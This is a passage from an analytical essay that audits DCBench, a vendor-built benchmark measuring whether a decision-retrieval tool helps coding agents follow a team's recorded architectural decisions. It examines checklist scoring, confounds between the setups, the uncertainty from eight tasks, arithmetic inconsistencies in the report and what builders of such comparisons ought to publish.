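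The essay is one practitioner's account, so it can't show how common this is. It recommends telling agents that accepted records are binding and replaced ones are history, and to stop and discuss any conflict between a record and the task. Few scoring schemes can credit that response. An agent that stops to ask about the storage design submits no patch and scores zero, like the baseline in TASK-003. A builder who wants to reward good judgement could include a few tasks with an outdated decision and award the points for raising the conflict.

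### The same dispute in medical examinations

Many medical schools test candidates by having them interview actors who play patients, while an examiner ticks off questions and actions on a checklist. In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (1999), Hodges, Regehr and colleagues compared 14 medical students, 14 family-medicine residents and 14 practising family doctors. Each interviewed two such patients for 15 minutes, and an examiner scored them on a yes-or-no checklist and gave them an overall rating. The practising doctors received the highest overall ratings and the lowest checklist scores.

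One explanation is that experienced doctors recognise a condition sooner and skip questions they no longer need, which lowers their score on a checklist that rewards thoroughness. But the study was small, and the three groups didn't differ significantly in how often they reached the right diagnosis. The overall ratings may therefore reflect a confident manner as well as skill.

Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015) reviewed 45 studies of simulated medical tasks that had used both checklists and overall ratings. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.76, and examiners agreed with one another about equally well on both. Checklists also distinguished between levels of training better than earlier work had suggested. However, overall ratings were more consistent across tasks, and the reviewers thought these ratings might capture finer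 aspects of expertise.

The choice of checklist items matters too. Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014) compared checklists of about 20 items with shorter versions that kept only the items that helped distinguish between possible diagnoses, and the evidence favoured the shorter versions.

The comparison with code is limited because a doctor may have a good reason to skip a question, whereas the company's auditors won't accept an unlogged export, however experienced the programmer is. The medical evidence counts most against items that reward visible effort, such as a new settings file or a direct call to a function that an existing helper already calls. It counts much less against an item that states a required result, such as a log entry for every export.

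### What a checklist does better than an overall verdict

Overall judgement also has weaknesses. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches that their own projects had merged, although they rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the last few details. By contrast, a program that checks the length of a commit message gives the same result every time, and anyone can read its code to see how it reached that result.

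A checklist also gives a developer something specific to fix. A failed audit-log item, for example, points to one function and one missing call. In PACE-Bench, Liu and colleagues traced 72% of the lost points to incomplete features and missing connections. They used this kind of diagnosis to improve the software that runs the agent, and over several versions the average score rose from 59.4 to 63.0 with the same model. They measured the gain on the tasks they had used for the diagnosis, so some of it may not carry over to other work.

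Checklists are also easier to fix than scores based on overall impressions. A builder can ask maintainers to judge a sample of patches without seeing the scores, then look at the high-scoring patches they reject. If a maintainer rejects an export patch with a score of 6 out of 6 because the exported file has the wrong rows, the builder needs a functional test. If the reason is an unwritten rule about file names, the builder can write the rule down and add a checklist item for it.

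## Comparing two setups and reading the difference

Teams also use checklists to find out whether a tool helps, by running the same agent with and without it. In DCBench, the baseline scored 46% and the setup with Brief's retrieval system scored 95%. To attribute the 49-point difference to the tool, readers need to know what else differed between the setups. They also need to know whether eight tasks are enough to predict a similar gain elsewhere.

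### What changed besides the retrieval

Both setups had the same repository and the same prompts, with no hints about the scored decisions. Dillon and Varanasi ran almost everything else differently:

| | Baseline | With Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions | None | Retrieved in 8 to 13 tool calls per task |
| Other product information | None | User profiles, customer requests, competitors |
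| Written specification | None | Yes, with acceptance criteria |
| Advice during the build | None | Available on request |
| Time limit per task | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Average time per task | 5.1 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Model fees for all eight tasks | $4.13 | $5.28 |

According to the paper, both setups used Claude Opus 4.6 for planning and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 for writing code. Yet its limitations section describes the baseline as having no planning step. The two setups used almost the same number of tokens, and Brief attributes the second setup's higher cost to heavier use of Opus. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger model planning the work.

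The time limit may matter too. The baseline's average time was slightly over its limit, even though its TASK-003 run ended after four turns. The recorded times may include setup, but many runs probably reached or nearly reached the limit. An agent short of time may not write any tests, and the baseline wrote none. Dillon and Varanasi don't report how many runs timed out.

The software that ran the model also differed. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The model solved 58.0% of them in Claude Code and 79.8% in another coding tool, ForgeCode. Changing the software can therefore move the same model's score by more than 20 points.

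Both setups scored 100% on the two control tasks, rate limiting and the audit log viewer. Brief argues that this rules out a general improvement, but these tasks would show no gap even if the second setup were better at everything, because the baseline already has the maximum score. A more useful control would include only decisions visible in the code and be hard enough for the baseline to miss some.

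Agents could pass three of DCBench's items, worth 5 points in total, without Brief's records. The setup with Brief passed all three, which weakens Brief's argument because planning, advice or extra time could explain the improvement. Only the 5 points for hidden decisions (12 percentage points) required outside information or a lucky guess.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Dillon and Varanasi accept that their benchmark can't separate retrieval from the specification and the advice. They call the lack of stronger baselines their most important limitation and propose the first three of these setups:

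| Setup | What the agent gets | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Specification only | A plan with acceptance criteria, based on the prompt and code | How much planning helps without the team's records |
| Context only | The retrieved information as text, with no specification or advice | How much the information helps by itself |
| Hand-written criteria | Acceptance criteria written by a person | How close automatic retrieval comes to a careful human |
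| Plain file | All 15 decisions in AGENTS.md | Whether the team needs a retrieval product |

Every setup should have the same models, coding tool and time limit. The baseline also needs a rerun with 30 minutes per task.

The first two setups would also show whether context and specification reinforce each other. Let N be the score with neither, S with a specification only, C with context only and B with both:

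gain from context without a specification = C − N

gain from context with a specification = B − S

If N, S, C and B were 46%, 58%, 75% and 95%, context would add 29 points without a specification and 37 with one. Dillon and Varanasi expect a similar pattern, suggesting that retrieval makes it possible to follow a hidden decision and that the structured workflow makes the agent do so reliably. If the effect of context depends on the specification in this way, no single figure describes how much of the gap is due to retrieval.

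Another study suggests that context alone might help much less than the full system. In the revision experiment by Yu and colleagues, supplying the constraints lowered the share of patches with a violation by at most about 6 percentage points. However, their constraints came from real code reviews, while DCBench uses decisions that its designers expected an uninformed agent to miss.

The plain file is the most useful comparison for anyone thinking of buying a retrieval product, because many teams already record their architectural decisions in one (*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, 2026). DCBench's 15 decisions would probably fit on a page or two.

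Agents can do better with a plain file than with information they have to fetch. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* tested agents on Next.js features too new to be in their training data. Without documentation, they passed 53% of the tasks. Packaging the documentation as a skill didn't raise the pass rate, because in 56% of cases the agent never opened it. An explicit instruction to use the skill raised the rate to 79%, and an 8-kilobyte index in AGENTS.md raised it to 100%. Vercel had expected the skill to do better. However, these tasks tested knowledge of a framework, and Brief's workflow makes retrieval a fixed step, so its agent is less likely to skip it.

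Other evidence on plain files is less favourable. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed the instructions in such files but didn't complete significantly more tasks. A file could therefore raise a compliance score without producing more working patches. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which the files raised inference costs by about 20%, and recommends testing each file by running the same tasks with and without it while keeping the model, prompts, tools and grading fixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) follows a similar plan, in which two agents attempt every task three times under each of three ways of supplying context.

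DCBench is also too small to show the main advantage retrieval should have. An agent can read all 15 decisions, but a company with thousands of records can't put them all in every prompt. A fairer test of both methods would add several hundred irrelevant or outdated decisions to both the file and Brief's store.

The missing setups would have been cheap to run. At the costs DCBench reports, model fees for three runs of all eight tasks total $12 to $16. Someone would also have to build each setup and score the patches.

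### Scoring the decisions that the product stores

Even with those extra setups, the comparison would be partly circular, because Dillon and Varanasi had stored every scored decision in Brief. In TASK-001, Brief put the `withAuditLog()` rule in the specification for one of the two setups, and the check then looked for that name in both patches.

Dillon and Varanasi acknowledge that the benchmark tests whether retrieving external decisions helps an agent follow them, which is narrower than whether the system produces better software. The test still has some value, because Brief could have retrieved the wrong record, or the agent could have ignored the right one, as agents in SWE-CC often did with rules in a local file. The 95% result shows that storage, retrieval and coding worked together on these tasks.

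But in DCBench the store contains every decision that counts. Real teams forget to record decisions, word them badly or drop them without updating the record. A less circular test would start with a real team's records as they stood before anyone chose the tasks. Maintainers who don't work for the vendor would then list the decisions that apply to each task, whether or not the store contains them. If c is the share of those decisions that the store covers:

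expected compliance = c × (rate on covered decisions) + (1 − c) × (rate on the others)

Suppose the store covers 60% of the decisions, and the agent honours 95% of those and 45% of the rest. The score would be 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45%, or 75%. If the same agent without the tool honoured 45% of all the decisions, the gain would be 30 points, instead of the 50 it would be if the store covered every decision.

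### What eight tasks can establish

Both setups attempted the same tasks, so the gap on each task is the natural unit for measuring uncertainty:

| Task | Baseline | With Brief | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASK-001, CSV export | 50% | 83% | 33 |
| TASK-003, pagination | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| TASK-004, notifications | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| TASK-006, dark mode | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| TASK-008, bulk delete | 25% | 100% | 75 |
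| TASK-009, search | 29% | 100% | 71 |
| TASK-012, rate limiting | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| TASK-013, audit log viewer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| **Average** | **44%** | **95%** | **51** |

The average gap is 50.6 points, slightly larger than the headline figure because it counts every task equally. The gaps have a standard deviation of 41.4 points, and dividing by the square root of 8 gives a standard error of 14.6. The multiplier for a 95% interval with eight observations is 2.36, so the interval is 50.6 ± 34.6, or roughly 16 to 85 points. This interval is approximate because there are only eight gaps and half of them are exactly 0 or 100.

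A simpler test counts only which setup scored higher on each task. The setup with Brief scored higher on six tasks and tied on two. If the setups were equally good, the same one would score higher on all six untied tasks about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the result on tasks like these.

Dillon and Varanasi ran each task three times in each setup, for 48 runs, and present the low variation between runs as evidence that the gap is robust. The low variation shows that the agents behaved consistently on these eight tasks, but not how they would do on other tasks. If the three runs of each task had identical scores, treating the 24 pairs of runs as 24 separate tasks would shrink the interval to about 34 to 67 points without adding any information.

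The runs seem to have been nearly identical. The reported standard deviation was at most 0.5 points per task. A 2-point item that passed in two runs and failed in the third would alone have given a standard deviation of at least 0.9. So if the reported figure is right, no 2-point or 3-point item can have switched between a full pass and a full fail.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the value of repetition with 16 models, 99 programming problems and five runs of each. They split the uncertainty in a score into two parts:

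variance of the score = (variance between problems + average variance within a problem / number of runs) / number of problems

More runs reduce only the second part. In the main analysis, unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval from a single run by 14% for the median model and by no more than 23% for any model. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all the runs as if they were independent, the intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting results on new problems. Based on the variation reported for DCBench, going from three runs to an unlimited number would narrow the interval by about 2% at most, while about 25 tasks of the same kind would halve it.

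The same pattern appears in longer coding tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 tasks. The choice of tasks added an uncertainty of 3.3 to 5.5 points either way, compared with 0.4 to 1.9 points from rerunning the agents. The top two models differed by 3.6 points, with a paired interval from −1.4 to 9.7, so even 100 tasks couldn't separate them. DCBench can detect a difference with eight tasks only because the gaps it measures are so large.

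The interval for DCBench also assumes that the tasks are independent, but the audit-log and `withAuth` decisions each appear in three tasks, and all eight tasks use one application. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), intervals that ignore such similarity can be far too narrow. Adding tasks wouldn't necessarily help, because *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that more tasks can't remove uncertainty from the benchmark itself or from the software around the model. Another hundred tasks in Prism Analytics would mainly give a more precise estimate of Brief's effect there.

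Most importantly, the interval only describes how the average might vary if Dillon and Varanasi wrote more tasks in the same way, again picking decisions they expected the agent to miss. The gain in ordinary work could easily be below 16 points, because ordinary tasks may involve few decisions that an agent can't find. Changing the formula can't correct for this without data from ordinary tasks.

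### Checking the report's arithmetic

Several of DCBench's published figures don't agree with each other:

| Published figure | Conflict |
|---|---|
| TASK-004 with Brief scores 3 of 4 | Both 2-point items are marked as passed, which makes 4 of 4 |
| TASK-001 with Brief scores 5 of 6 | One run in three reportedly lost a single point, which averages 5.67 |
| The baseline follows the login-code freeze in 2 of 2 cases | The decision is scored in only one task |
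| There are 2 blocking, 5 important and 5 informational decisions | These add up to 12, but there are 15 decisions |
| The decisions fall into categories of 6, 4, 2, 1 and 1 | These add up to 14 |
| Compliance improves "by 49%" | The gain is 49 percentage points; the score itself rises by 105%, from 19 points to 39 |

The decision counts don't affect the score. Neither does the error about the login code, because the baseline's total of 19 points is correct when that decision counts once. The first two conflicts do affect it, and correcting them would help Brief. Dillon and Varanasi write that the lost point in TASK-001 was the only one Brief's setup didn't fully earn. If so, its average should be 40.67 of 41 points, or 99%.

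Partial credit works in the other direction, since the agent with Brief got some for its flawed `withAuditLog` call and the baseline got none for its half-met search item. These calculations show how such choices affect the gap, along with doubts about three of the tasks that came up earlier:

| Change | Baseline | With Brief | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 19/41 = 46% | 39/41 = 95% | 49 |
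| Correct Brief's scores in TASK-001 and TASK-004 | 19/41 = 46% | 40.67/41 = 99% | 53 |
| Give the baseline 2 of 3 points for the search item | 21/41 = 51% | 39/41 = 95% | 44 |
| Leave out TASK-003, where pagination may have existed already | 19/36 = 53% | 34/36 = 94% | 42 |
| Leave out the two items whose rules may not apply (TASK-006 and TASK-008) | 19/35 = 54% | 33/35 = 94% | 40 |
| Make the last three changes together | 21/30 = 70% | 28/30 = 93% | 23 |

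The setup with Brief leads in every row, so these problems change the size of the result but not its direction. In the last row, however, the gap shrinks by more than half and the statistical evidence is weaker. Brief's setup would lead on four tasks and tie on three, and a split that one-sided would happen by chance about one time in eight.

### How much the human review adds

The paper mentions a review of "16 PR pairs", but DCBench released 16 pull requests, which make eight pairs. The reviewer therefore seems to have judged one patch per task from each setup, or a third of the 48 runs. Dillon and Varanasi don't explain how they chose those runs.

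The reviewer didn't know which setup had produced each patch, but could probably have guessed. Patches from the setup with Brief added an average of 384 lines per task and always included tests, while the baseline patches added about 160 lines and never included any. After a few patches, anyone would notice the two styles, and a reviewer who prefers thorough work might start to favour the longer patches with tests.

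The reviewer's compliance scores add little, since they came from the script's own patterns. The verdict on whether each patch was ready to merge is more informative, because the reviewer could consider the whole patch. However, the pattern check just before it may have influenced the answer.

Accepting eight out of eight also suggests a lenient standard. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged. At that rate, eight acceptances in a row would happen about 5% of the time. This is only a rough comparison because the projects and reviewers were different. Including a few human-written patches in DCBench would have shown how strict its reviewer was.

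The vendor's cost claim depends on these verdicts. Dividing each setup's fees by its number of accepted patches gives $2.07 for the baseline and $0.66 with Brief. Neither figure includes the reviewer's time, which probably costs more than the model and likely increases with patch length.

A stronger review would use several people who know the recorded decisions but haven't seen the checks. For SWE-Shield, two annotators independently judged whether each of 2,458 constraints was sound and relevant to its issue, and a third settled their disagreements. Yu and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 for the first two, so readers can see how far the labels depend on who made them. DCBench has only 16 patches, so the same procedure would be practical there for judging both compliance and merge-readiness.

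### What to publish with a comparison

Most of the problems in this audit are visible only because Dillon and Varanasi published so much. They released the repository, decisions, prompts, scoring program and 16 pull requests, and they discuss the main confounds openly. A complete report would include:

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every item, with the decision's full text and source | Judge whether the rule applied and whether the agent could have found it |
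| Every check, with patches that should pass and fail | Look for false passes and false fails |
| The weights, fixed before the first run | Recalculate the score with their own priorities |
| The patch and log from every run | Score the work again or review it independently |
| The result for each item in each run | Check the totals and calculate intervals |
| Functional test results for each patch | See whether compliant patches work |
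| Models, software versions, time limits and excluded runs | Look for differences other than the tool under study |
| Who chose the tasks, wrote the checks and paid for the work | Consider how their interests could have affected the result |

The paired patches in every SWE-Gate task (He et al.) are a good model for the second row. DCBench's 16 pull requests aren't enough to recalculate averages over 48 runs.

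*Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends committing to the planned comparisons before the first run and keeping complete logs, including failures and retries. These logs matter most when runs hit a limit. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran 84 runs that had reached the step or output limit: 55 from Gemini 3.8 Flash, 27 from Claude Opus 5.5 and 2 from Grok 4.6. Because they report the count for each model, readers can see which models the reruns could have helped. Gorinova and colleagues also want every leaderboard entry to include at least one test that changes something other than the model and compares the result with a fixed baseline.

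If a builder publishes everything, future models may train on the tasks. In a comparison like DCBench's, that could make a tool look less useful, since a model that has memorized the decisions no longer needs the tool to retrieve them. Vrdoljak and colleagues released 24 tasks with their environments, graders and results, and kept the other 76 private. A builder could also publish the full material for the first comparison and write new tasks for the next.

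Disclosing who built the benchmark takes only a sentence or two. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, discloses that its authors' employer sells agent-security products, which creates a conflict of interest in how they collected and classified cases. In DCBench, employees of the company that sells the tool wrote the decisions, tasks, checks and weights. Because the scoring program is public, an independent team could repeat the comparison using its own tasks and decisions and taking only the retrieval system from Brief.
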